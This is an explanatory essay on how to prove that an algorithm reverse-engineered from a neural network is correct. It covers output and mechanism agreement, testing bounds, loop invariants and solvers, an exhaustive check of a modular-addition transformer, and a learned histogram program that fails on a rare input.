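# What counts as a proof that a neural network's reverse-engineered algorithm is correct

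## What a proof of correctness has to show

A neural network is a function built from a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Its input is a list of numbers, which may represent an image, a sentence or a pair of integers. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights over many rounds until the outputs fit a set of examples. When training ends, the weights stop changing and the network is a fixed function. The same input always gives the same output, which anyone with the weights could in principle work out by hand.

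A neural network's weights fully determine how it behaves, but they are hard to read. A network that has learned to add may contain thousands of numbers and nothing that looks like an instruction to add. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations, with the aim of "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". Researchers usually do this by looking for circuits. A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that carries out a particular task, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as an account of how components at different layers causally interact. Reverse-engineering an algorithm from the weights means finding a circuit, working out what each piece computes, and writing the result down as a procedure that a person could follow.

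The write-up of a network's reverse-engineered algorithm is a hypothesis, and the researcher has to connect it to the network's weights. This differs from the problem of proving ordinary programs correct, which computer scientists have studied since the 1940s. An ordinary program's text is the algorithm, so a proof about the text is also a proof about what the machine will do, as long as the compiler and the hardware work.

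### Three claims that are easy to run together

Any claim of correctness needs a domain, which is the set of inputs the claim covers, and a specification, which states exactly the right output for each of those inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains its method with a network that takes three digits x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and outputs their sum. The domain is the 1,000 possible triples, and the specification is x + y + z. The proposed algorithm adds x and y, keeps the subtotal, then adds z.

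*Algorithm correctness* is the claim that the proposed algorithm, taken as mathematics, meets the specification. This is trivial for the three digits and doesn't involve the network. *Output agreement* is the claim that the network gives the same output as the algorithm on all 1,000 triples. *Mechanism agreement* is the claim that the network computes that output using the algorithm's intermediate steps, so that an internal quantity serves as the subtotal x + y and later layers combine it with z.

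A wide enough network can act as a lookup table by devoting one hidden unit to each triple and storing 1,000 separate answers. Its outputs match the adder's on every triple, but it never computes a subtotal, so output agreement holds and mechanism agreement fails. If the network instead adds properly except that it gives 26 for 9 + 9 + 9, the algorithm is still correct, but output agreement fails. A researcher might also describe a faulty network perfectly. If the network caps every total at 26 and the proposed algorithm includes the cap, the two agree in their outputs and possibly in every step, but the algorithm is wrong.

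Algorithm correctness and output agreement over the same domain together guarantee that the network's answers are right, whatever goes on inside it. Mechanism agreement isn't needed for this guarantee, but it matters because it is usually what researchers mean when they report finding "the algorithm", and because knowing the mechanism can make a proof about outputs much shorter.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues test such a hypothesis with interchange interventions, which copy internal activity from one run of the network into another. For example, an experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), copies the activity at the place where the subtotal supposedly sits from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The full test covers every ordered pair of inputs, a million pairs for this small domain,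 and then repeats the swaps for the place that holds z. Some of these pairs match an input with itself, and those swaps change nothing, so a network that passes every test also agrees with the hypothesized algorithm on every ordinary output. Mechanism agreement in this strict sense is therefore a stronger condition than output agreement.

A network can give the right answer on every input without implementing the algorithm proposed for it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand, a network that computes logical AND on two inputs p and q, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One hidden unit computes 0.45p + 0.05q, the other computes 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network answers "true" when their sum is more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four answers are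 right. The proposed algorithm copies p into one variable and q into another, then combines them. To test whether the two hidden units match these variables, we can give the first unit its value from the run on (true, false) and the second its value from the run on (false, true). Under the algorithm, both variables are now true and the answer should be "true". But the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers "false".

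Six of the 32 possible swap tests fail like this, which gives a score of 81.25%. They fail because of the small weights of 0.05, which give each unit a little of the other unit's input. On the input (true, true), the total is too low without that extra 0.1. One further training step, aimed at a failed swap, changed the weights slightly and raised the score to 100% with the same four outputs as before.

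Even a perfect score may not show that the algorithm is correct, because the test depends on a translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be any invertible function, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm. They got 100% on swap tests from language models with random, untrained weights, on a task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence, so the score came from the translation rather than from anything the models had learned. Using simple translations doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of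 two inputs is true. They found 85 sub-networks that each did the job alone, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates.

There may be no neutral way to choose. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no precise equivalence relation captures when two programs express the same algorithm, rather than just compute the same function. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people to control it. That seems fair for a proof about outputs, since output agreement doesn't need a unique explanation. But accepting this reply for a claim about mechanism concedes a good deal, and such a claim is only as definite as the translation and tests that come with it.

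### What tests can establish

The obvious way to check output agreement is to run the network on a random sample of inputs from the domain and check the answers. If a fraction e of the inputs fails, one random test passes with probability 1 − e, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of e at which a clean run would have had a 5% chance. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this 3/n rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication.

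If a network passes all 1,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. This result is useful and takes little compute, but it still leaves room for many errors. A network that fails on one input in 10,000 will pass all 1,000 tests about nine times in ten.

The bound applies to the average failure rate over the inputs, so clean tests don't show whether the network is right on any particular untested input. The 95% describes the testing procedure, which would pass a network with a failure rate above the bound at most one time in twenty.

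The bound also depends on the distribution that the tester drew from, as an example adapted from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* shows. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion. A million random tests with no failures would bound the failure rate at three in a million, which still allows some 54 billion wrong products. If the circuit got every product wrong when both factors were below 1,000, a million uniformly random tests would have only about one chance in 18,000 of hitting such a pair, because random 27-bit integers are nearly always much larger. Someone who used the circuit for household accounts would run into the fault right away.

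Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", a remark he had already made in August 1969, in *Structured programming*. He argued that as long as the multiplier is a black box, we can only sample its behavior, so a convincing demonstration has to take the structure of the mechanism into account. This is also a reason to reverse-engineer a network before trying to prove anything about it.

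*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the remark has an exception when the set of inputs is finite, because one can then test all of them. The claim that the output is right for every input in the domain becomes a finite list of claims, and an exhaustive check establishes each one. Mathematicians call this a proof by cases. Neither the confidence level nor the distribution matters, because no input remains untested. Four runs prove the AND network correct, 1,000 would be enough for the three-digit adder, and 12,769 cover every pair of numbers modulo 113.

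A finite domain can still be too large to check exhaustively. Dijkstra's multiplier took tens of microseconds per product, and at that speed checking every product would have taken more than 10,000 years. An exhaustive check also doesn't show why the answers are right, and it supports no conclusion about inputs outside the domain. If the domain is infinite, as with sums of numbers of any length, enumeration never finishes, so the proof needs another method.

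### Invariants, ranking functions and Euclid's algorithm

Alan Turing set out the main idea in *Checking a Large Routine*, a short talk he gave in Cambridge in June 1949 (reproduced in Leroy 2021, *How can we reason about software?*). He began with the sum 1374 + 5906 + 6719 + 4337 + 7768 = 26104. A checker who has only the final total must redo the whole sum at one sitting because of the carries. If the person who did the sum also writes down the total of each column (34, 17, 29 and 23, from the right), the checker can verify each column separately, in any order, and then check one small addition. Turing proposed that programmers do the same for programs by stating what is true of the machine's memory at chosen points, so that each statement needs only a local check.

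To prove that a program with a loop is correct, we look for a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and that each round preserves. It therefore still holds when the loop ends, however many rounds there were. Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two positive integers, is a good example. It replaces a pair (a, b) with (b, r), where r is the remainder when a is divided by b. It stops when the second number is 0, and the first number is then the answer. For 252 and 105, the run goes as follows.

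| Round | a | b | Remainder of a divided by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 252 | 105 | 42 |
| 1 | 105 | 42 | 21 |
| 2 | 42 | 21 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | stop, answer 21 |

The invariant is that the current pair has the same common divisors as the original pair. Each round preserves it because a = qb + r, where q is the whole-number quotient. Any number that divides both a and b also divides r, which is a − qb, and any number that divides both b and r also divides a. At the end the pair is (21, 0). Every number divides 0, so the greatest common divisor of that pair is 21, and by the invariant it is also the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105. The argument doesn't depend on those two numbers, so it covers every pair of positive integers, which enumeration could not do.

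The argument so far establishes partial correctness, which means that any answer the procedure gives is right. It does not rule out the procedure running forever without giving an answer. For example, a broken version of the algorithm that only swaps the two numbers in each round would turn (252, 105) into (105, 252) and back again, forever. The swap preserves the invariant, and this version is partially correct because it never gives a wrong answer. In a Stanford report, Manna and Waldinger call a program totally correct if it satisfies its output specification and terminates.

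To prove termination, one needs a ranking function, a quantity that falls in every round and cannot fall forever. In Euclid's algorithm, the second number is such a quantity. It runs 105, 42, 21, 0 in the example, and it always falls because a remainder is smaller than the divisor. Since it is a non-negative whole number, it can fall only finitely many times. This second condition is essential because a quantity that halves in each round (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) can fall forever. Turing asked programmers to supply such a decreasing quantity along with their other statements. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, generalized the method by requiring the quantity to take its values in a well-ordered set, which contains no infinite decreasing sequence.

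Two years later Tony Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, turned the reasoning about invariants into formal rules. Under his rule for loops, if a condition P is true before the loop starts, and each round preserves P when the loop's test B is true, then P is true and B is false when the loop ends. Hoare applied the rule to a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, adding 1 to a quotient q each time and keeping what is left as r. The invariant is x = r + y × q. If y = 0, r never shrinks and the loop never ends. Hoare's theorem about the program is still true in that case, because his rules describe a program's results only "provided that the program successfully terminates".

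Partial and total correctness are equivalent for a single pass through a neural network, called a forward pass, because it always finishes. Sutter and colleagues define a deep network as a fixed sequence of layer functions, where each takes the output of the layer before. The number of layers still to run is a ranking function. In a 12-layer network, it falls by one with each layer, from 12 to 0, whatever the input. Each layer also performs a fixed number of operations.

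When a network runs in a loop, its fixed number of layers no longer guarantees that the computation halts. A language model, for example, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each forward pass yields a token, which the surrounding program appends to the input for the next pass, until the model outputs an end marker or reaches a limit set by the operator. The number of passes therefore depends on the outputs, as it does for any network with an output that signals when to stop. If a language model adds long numbers digit by digit in such a loop, a proof of total correctness needs a ranking function over the passes, such as the number of digits still to process. An operator's limit on passes guarantees termination but not total correctness, because a run that is cut short may not have produced an answer.

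### Proofs that a machine finds or checks

Floyd foresaw that programmers might supply only a few of the statements and leave the rest to a theorem-proving program. Such tools now exist. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* uses one called Why3 on Turing's example, a routine that computes factorials by repeated addition. For the outer loop, Filliâtre supplies an invariant (the counter r lies between 0 and n, and the stored value u is r factorial) and a decreasing quantity, n − r. Why3 turns such annotations into logical conditions and passes them to other programs to prove.

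Many of those programs are SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers. An SMT solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that there are none. To prove a claim, a researcher has the solver search for a counterexample. For example, suppose the AND network's inputs, p and q, can be any real numbers near 1, as they might be if they came from a noisy sensor. The two hidden units add up to 0.5p + 0.55q, and the output is "true" when this total is above 1. To check whether the output is "true" whenever p and q are both between 0.95 and 1, the researcher has the solver look for values in that range with a total of 1 or less. The solver can return p = q = 0.95, where the total is 0.9975, so the claim is false. Between 0.96 and 1, the smallest possible total is 1.008, so the solver reports that no such values exist, which proves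 the claim for infinitely many inputs at once. Real networks are harder to check because a unit that replaces negative numbers by zero behaves in two different ways, and the number of combinations can double with every such unit. If the solver runs out of time, the claim is neither proved nor disproved.

A proof assistant such as Lean, by contrast, mainly checks proofs that a person or another program has written in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This suits arguments by induction, like the one for Euclid's algorithm, where the domain is infinite and the proof needs an idea such as an invariant. The kernel can't confirm that the formal statement is the one that matters. If a researcher formalises an algorithm read off a network and proves in Lean that it adds correctly, the proof establishes algorithm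 correctness but not output agreement. To establish output agreement as well, the formal statement has to include the network's weights, or a separate argument has to connect them to the algorithm.

A proof must also account for the arithmetic the network runs on. Hoare warned that computer arithmetic differs from mathematicians' arithmetic. For example, on a machine that can represent only 0, 1, 2 and 3, 3 + 1 may be undefined, or 3, or 0, depending on how the designers chose to handle overflow. Networks normally run on rounded numbers, so a proof about exact weights applies to the running network only if rounding can't change an answer. In the AND network, four of the six failed swaps give a total of exactly 1, which is the threshold, so an error in the last decimal place could reverse the result.

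## Modular addition, checked on all 12,769 inputs

To add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, we add them as usual and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of inputs, few enough for a computer to run them all in moments. The task became a standard test case for reverse engineering after Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the procedure a small network uses, which a person would be unlikely to think of.

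The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a single layer. Its three input tokens are a, b and an equals sign, and an embedding matrix turns each into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. A hidden layer of 512 units processes the result, and an unembedding matrix produces 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer c. The network's output is the answer with the highest logit.

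Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, for 40,000 rounds. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about round 10,000, when it rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The 3/n rule can mislead if the tests are the training pairs. Passing 3,830 random tests would put the failure rate below 0.08%, but at round 2,000 the network would have passed on all 3,830 training pairs and still failed on most of the others, because training had fitted it to those 3,830.

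### Adding angles on a circle

The algorithm treats numbers as positions on a circle. We pick a whole number k, called the frequency, and place each number n at the angle 2πkn/113, where 2π is a full turn. Going from n to n + 1 moves us k/113 of a turn. If k = 14, the number 100 lands at 44/113 of a turn, because 14 × 100 = 1,400 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113, and 50 lands at 22/113. The two angles add up to 66/113 of a turn, which is the position of 37, or 150 − 113. Full turns don't change a position on the circle, so the algorithm needs no separate step to subtract 113.

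The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of the point on the circle. The steps are as follows, where w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for each of a few key frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the hidden layer combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The identities are cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
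3. The output matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for each possible answer c, as cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, this takes only multiplication by stored weights and addition.
4. The output matrices also add up these cosines over the key frequencies. The total is the logit of c, and the answer with the highest logit is the output.

Nanda and colleagues called this algorithm Fourier multiplication, after the mathematics of breaking functions into waves. Li (2024) recounts in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* that others later named it the "clock" algorithm to distinguish it from a "pizza" variant that some networks learn. The key frequencies in the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

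### Why the algorithm is correct

The identities are exact, so the score of an answer c is the sum of cos(2πkd/113) over the key frequencies k, where d = a + b − c. A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that 113 divides kd. Because 113 is prime and doesn't divide k, which lies between 1 and 112, it must divide d.

Exactly one c from 0 to 112 makes a + b − c a multiple of 113, and that c is the right answer. Every cosine equals 1 for that c and is less than 1 for any other c. The right answer therefore scores higher than every other c, for all a and b.

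The argument works for any prime modulus and any choice of one or more frequencies. It also works if the frequencies have unequal weights, as they do in a trained network, so long as the weights are positive. If the modulus isn't prime, the argument can fail for some frequencies. On a 12-hour clock with k = 4, the cosine returns to 1 every three hours, so the algorithm can't distinguish 5 o'clock from 2, 8 or 11.

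In exact arithmetic, a single frequency k is enough to pick out the right answer, but the margin is small. As the difference d between a wrong answer and the right one runs from 1 to 112, the remainder when kd is divided by 113 also takes every value from 1 to 112. So whatever k is, one wrong answer gives a remainder of 1. Its cosine is cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only about 0.0015 below the right answer's cosine of 1. For k = 14, the closest wrong answers are 8 away from the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than 113.

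Adding a second frequency helps because different wrong answers score close to the correct one. At k = 35, the answers 8 away from the correct one score −0.99. Nanda and colleagues give this as the reason the network uses several frequencies. The table gives the five cosines for three wrong answers, rounded to two decimals.

| Frequency k | 1 away | 8 away | 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
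| 35 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |
| Lead of the right answer (5 minus the sum) | 6.97 | 3.60 | 2.41 |

The margin is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. We checked every distance from 1 to 56 (greater distances repeat the same values), and the smallest lead is about 2.41, over answers 16 away from the right one. The lead over immediate neighbours is about 7. The margin is more than 1,500 times what it would be with a single frequency.

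A wide margin is useful because a trained network only approximates the algorithm. If every logit were within 1.2 of its ideal value, on a scale where each cosine has amplitude 1, no wrong answer could get a higher logit than the right one. With a single frequency, the tolerance would be below 0.0008.

Nanda and colleagues fitted the network's logits to a weighted sum of the five cosines. The fit explained 95% of the variance across all 1,442,897 logits, 113 for each pair. Because this figure is an average, the other 5% could be spread thinly over all the pairs, or it could be concentrated in a few and change the answer there. So a correct algorithm and a close fit don't yet prove that the network and the algorithm give the same answer on every pair.

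### Running every pair

Nanda and colleagues tested the network on every pair they had not used in training, so the training and test pairs together make up the whole domain. They report 100% accuracy on the training pairs but write only that accuracy on the test pairs rose to "near 100%". That isn't enough for a proof, because a network that is wrong on one of the 12,769 pairs is still more than 99.99% accurate.

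But we can use another figure they report, the loss, to rule out errors. The loss on a pair is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer (the logits convert into probabilities that add up to 1). If a wrong answer has the highest logit, p is at most 1/2, so the loss on that pair is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. One error among the 8,939 test pairs would therefore make the average loss at least 0.69/8,939, or about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵. The reported average is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than 300 times smaller. The network must be right on every test pair, and therefore on all 12,769 pairs.

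The same figure limits how close any test pair can come to failing. Even if a single pair accounted for the entire loss, its loss would be about 0.0021. The right answer would then have a probability of at least 0.997, and its logit would lead every other by about 6 or more. Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic are thousands of times smaller, so the answers on the test pairs shouldn't change from one machine to another. All of this relies on one published number, but Nanda and colleagues also released the trained weights, so anyone can run the pairs and count the errors.

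The result is a proof about the outputs of one particular set of weights. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points. Each learned its own three or four key frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53. Their test losses are just as low, so the same arithmetic rules out test errors, but each network needs its own check.

A check at one modulus also gives no guarantee about another. With a modulus of 53, the original training settings never produced a network that worked on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained one that did only by making the penalty on large weights five times stronger. The proof that the algorithm is correct holds for 53 as well as 113, so the failures came from training.

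Some of the other variants make mistakes even at 113. Three networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the hidden units at each training step, averaged 99.7% accuracy over the whole domain, or about 40 wrong pairs each. For networks with two layers, the paper reports an average of 99.6% over the whole domain in one place and more than 99.95% on the test pairs in another, and even the higher figure allows up to four wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues still conclude that these two-layer networks also use some variation of the Fourier algorithm, so a network can apparently more or less use a correct algorithm and get some sums wrong.

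Compute also limits checking every input, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the modulus. A modulus of a million would take a trillion runs.

### Testing the mechanism

A lookup table would also pass this check, so Nanda and colleagues tested mechanism agreement by looking inside the network. They used the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies. The combined matrix from the hidden layer to the logits consists almost entirely of cosines and sines at the five key frequencies, with a remainder of under 0.55% of its size. It projects the hidden layer onto ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activity along those directions.

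They then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a network and measure the effect. Keeping only the activity along the ten directions halved the loss. Removing only that activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting all the non-key frequencies cut it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas, each built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. This raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

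The Fourier transform of the logits ran over all 12,769 pairs, and the losses are averages over all 8,939 test pairs, so none of these checks used a random sample. Where the loss stayed near its original level or fell, the ln 2 argument applies again, so the altered network was right on every test pair. This would be hard to explain if the ten directions were incidental to the computation.

The evidence is weaker for the middle of the network. The replacement left 79 hidden units unchanged, and how the hidden layer multiplies sines by cosines remained unexplained. It's also a slight problem that some ablations improved the loss. They presumably removed noise, but that noise is part of the trained network, so the cleaned-up version that matches the algorithm better is a different network.

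In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) also pointed out that Nanda and colleagues had tested the steps of the algorithm separately, so they hadn't checked whether small errors build up from one step to the next. Palumbo and colleagues proposed four conditions, which they call axioms. Testing them takes two translations, one from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables and one back.

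| Axiom | Procedure | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the network and the algorithm from the input up to the same step | Their intermediate values |
| Component equivalence | Take the network's values before a step and apply the algorithm's version of that step | The network's values after the step |
| Prefix replaceability | Run the algorithm up to a step, translate its values into network activity and let the network finish | The network's usual answer |
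| Component replaceability | Replace one step of the network with the algorithm's version | The network's usual answer |

Each axiom allows a failure rate of up to ε. If every step on its own meets component equivalence with a failure rate of ε, the guaranteed bound after i steps is only iε, so the prefix tests can detect accumulated errors that the component tests miss. Palumbo and colleagues showed this with a different network, which they had trained on logic problems, by corrupting 1% of the clauses that the first step of its hypothesised algorithm passes on. For the last step, the bound from component equivalence stayed at 0.4%, but the bound from prefix equivalence rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

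For the modular addition network, they divided the algorithm into three steps: encoding the inputs, adding the angles, and scoring the answers. They report a perfect match, with an ε of 0.000335, which is the 95% upper bound for zero failures in 8,939 tests. They present this as a statistical estimate, but 8,939 is also the number of pairs outside the training set, which implies that they tested every held-out pair. They had used the training pairs to fit the two translations. If they had also tested those pairs and found no failures, they would have proved by cases that the axioms hold for those translations.

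The translations are linear maps, which is reassuring because Sutter and colleagues showed that unrestricted translations can match any network to any algorithm. Fitting the translations on some pairs and testing them on others is a further safeguard, but it does little to check the encoding step. Every number from 0 to 112 almost certainly appears among the 3,830 training pairs, so the held-out pairs are only new combinations of numbers already used in fitting.

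I am less convinced by the match for the step that adds the angles.

The cosines and sines are continuous, so they can't be expected to match exactly, and the result depends on what counts as equal. When Palumbo and colleagues rounded the values to one decimal place, both equivalence axioms failed on essentially every pair. This is a strict test, because ten numbers have to agree at once and the fits that Nanda and colleagues published are typically off by 0.1 to 0.2. But to get a perfect match, Palumbo and colleagues had to treat two sets of values as equal whenever they had the same effect on the final answers of both the network and the algorithm. They acknowledge that this makes the check close to another test of the network's outputs, when it was meant to test the network's interior.

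The replaceability results don't depend on this choice. When the later layers received the algorithm's cosines and sines, translated into network activity, they gave their usual answer on every held-out pair. The values they normally receive only approximate the algorithm's, so mechanism agreement holds here up to a tolerance. The final answers are the only evidence that this tolerance is small enough.

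Li trained transformers of the same size on the same task, but restricted most of their weights to −1 and +1. The embedding again had a few strong frequencies, but with more noise around them, and Li couldn't establish exactly which algorithm the network had learned. The test loss was about 0.01, which is compatible with wrong answers on up to 1.4% of the test pairs.

### The objection that enumeration is not proof

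Running Nanda and colleagues' network once takes roughly 280,000 multiplications, so running it on all 12,769 input pairs takes about 3.5 billion. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds, without a break, would need more than a thousand years. Nobody can read through such a calculation, and some philosophers and mathematicians would hesitate to call it a proof.

Mathematicians have had this argument before, about the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976. Because there are infinitely many maps, they first reduced the problem to a finite set of cases. A computer then checked every case, which took more than 1,000 hours, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. Appel and Haken wrote that nobody can check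 the proof without a computer. Some mathematicians complained that it lacked structure and elegance, as Secco and Pereira (2017) recount in *Proofs Versus Experiments*.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made a deeper objection in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). Mathematicians can normally survey a proof, going through it step by step until they are convinced. If only a computer can carry out the steps, our confidence in the theorem depends on evidence that the computer worked properly. Tymoczko argued that such knowledge is partly empirical, like the result of an experiment, and so is not a priori, although mathematical knowledge is supposed to be.

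Other philosophers replied that this standard would also disqualify much of traditional mathematics. Someone who does a long calculation by hand relies on memory, marks on paper and perhaps a colleague's checking, all of which can fail. These philosophers also distinguished finding a proof from checking it. The software that searches for a proof may be huge and unreliable, but this doesn't matter if a small, simple program can check what it finds.

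In a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that mathematicians could make the four-colour proof more convincing by relying on computers even more heavily. He said they should aim to run one program once, with a proof that the theorem holds if the program answers yes. Computer scientists call this property soundness, which means that the checker never accepts anything false.

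Checking of this kind now operates on a much larger scale. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a 17-million-line proof of this conjecture about prime numbers, after several independent checkers had accepted it. Two of those checkers had formal proofs of their own soundness. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled without an error.

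De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should be shareable and intelligible, and should give people insight. Their objection is about understanding, and a result can be certain without providing that. The desire for understanding also helps explain why mathematicians keep working on theorems that nobody doubts. A new proof of the four-colour theorem appeared in 2026, and Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) credits it with important new insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines used to represent maps.

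For modular addition, the short proof about cosines explains why the algorithm works, and anyone can read and check it. The enumeration only has to confirm that one set of weights gives the same outputs as the algorithm. Tymoczko's point also has less force here than for a theorem, because a claim about how a trained network behaves on a computer is already partly empirical. Anyone who suspects a faulty processor can repeat the run on another machine.

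A more practical objection is that the enumeration doesn't use the reverse engineering, so it takes as much computation as it would if nobody had found the algorithm. This is one reason to look for compact proofs, which use knowledge of the mechanism to avoid running every input.

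## A counting program that passed every sampled test and was wrong

Nanda and colleagues had to work out their network's algorithm by hand, and part of its hidden layer remained unexplained. Another approach is to restrict a network before training so that software can extract its algorithm afterwards. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduces restricted transformers, called Transformer Programs, whose trained weights convert automatically into Python code. If the conversion is exact, the code and the network agree at every step, and the only question left is whether the code is correct.

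An ordinary transformer mixes everything it has computed at a position into one long list of numbers. A Transformer Program instead keeps separate, named variables, and each component reads a few fixed variables and writes a new one. Some attention heads use a learned matching rule to pick one position and copy a value from it. Others add up the values from every position that matches, which allows them to count. Each feed-forward layer reads two variables and acts as a lookup table, which the converter writes out by trying every possible pair of values. A classifier then adds up learned weights to score each possible answer, and the program outputs the one with the highest score.

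Which variable a head reads is an all-or-nothing choice, but the usual training methods require quantities that can be adjusted gradually. During training, each component therefore uses a weighted mixture of its options. A setting called the temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01 over the run, which pushes the weights towards a single option. At the end, the converter keeps only the option with the most weight.

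In one of the tasks, the histogram, the network has to output how many times each value in a list occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] should give [2, 1, 2, 1]. Friedman and colleagues' program scored 100% on a test set of 2,000 sampled inputs. Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Learning Transformer Programs even better* and got 100% again, even with the smallest network they tried.

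### Seven copies of 4

In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained histogram programs on lists of one to seven values, each from 0 to 5. The four-layer program they selected gave a completely correct answer on every input in its sampled test set. They then searched for errors with an SMT solver, which found one. Given seven copies of 4, the program should output 7 at every position, but it outputs 6.

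The extracted code shows where this goes wrong.

1. An attention head applies the rule that a 4 matches every position that holds a 4. All seven positions match.
2. The head adds 1 for each match, so the count at every position is 7, which is correct.
3. The classifier scores the possible answers. Its table of weights has one column per answer, and the columns are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.
4. The program returns the label of the column with the highest score, which is 6.

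The program counts correctly but can't output 7, because its scores have no column for that answer. The converter had taken the list of answers from the training data, which contained no example with the answer 7. Such examples are rare, since only six of the 6 + 6² + … + 6⁷ = 335,922 possible inputs consist of seven copies of one value. If we draw 16,000 training inputs uniformly at random, we get none of those six about three times in four.

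This is a real example of the problem described earlier with the capped adder, where the extracted algorithm describes the network faithfully but is itself wrong. A reader who has the failing input can quickly understand the error from the code, but might not have noticed the missing column without that input.

Lee and colleagues also ran a second model, with the same configuration but a different random starting point, on all 335,922 inputs. It was wrong on 42 of them, including all six inputs with seven copies of a value. The other 36 were among the 216 inputs in which some value occurs exactly six times. The label 6 was available, so the missing label can't explain those 36 errors.

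The program fails on 42 of 335,922 inputs, or about 0.0125%. A test set of 2,000 uniformly random inputs, the size Friedman and colleagues used, would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time, because (1 − 42/335,922)²⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.78. The 3/n rule would then correctly put the failure rate below 0.15%, but the program would still be wrong. A tester would need about 24,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

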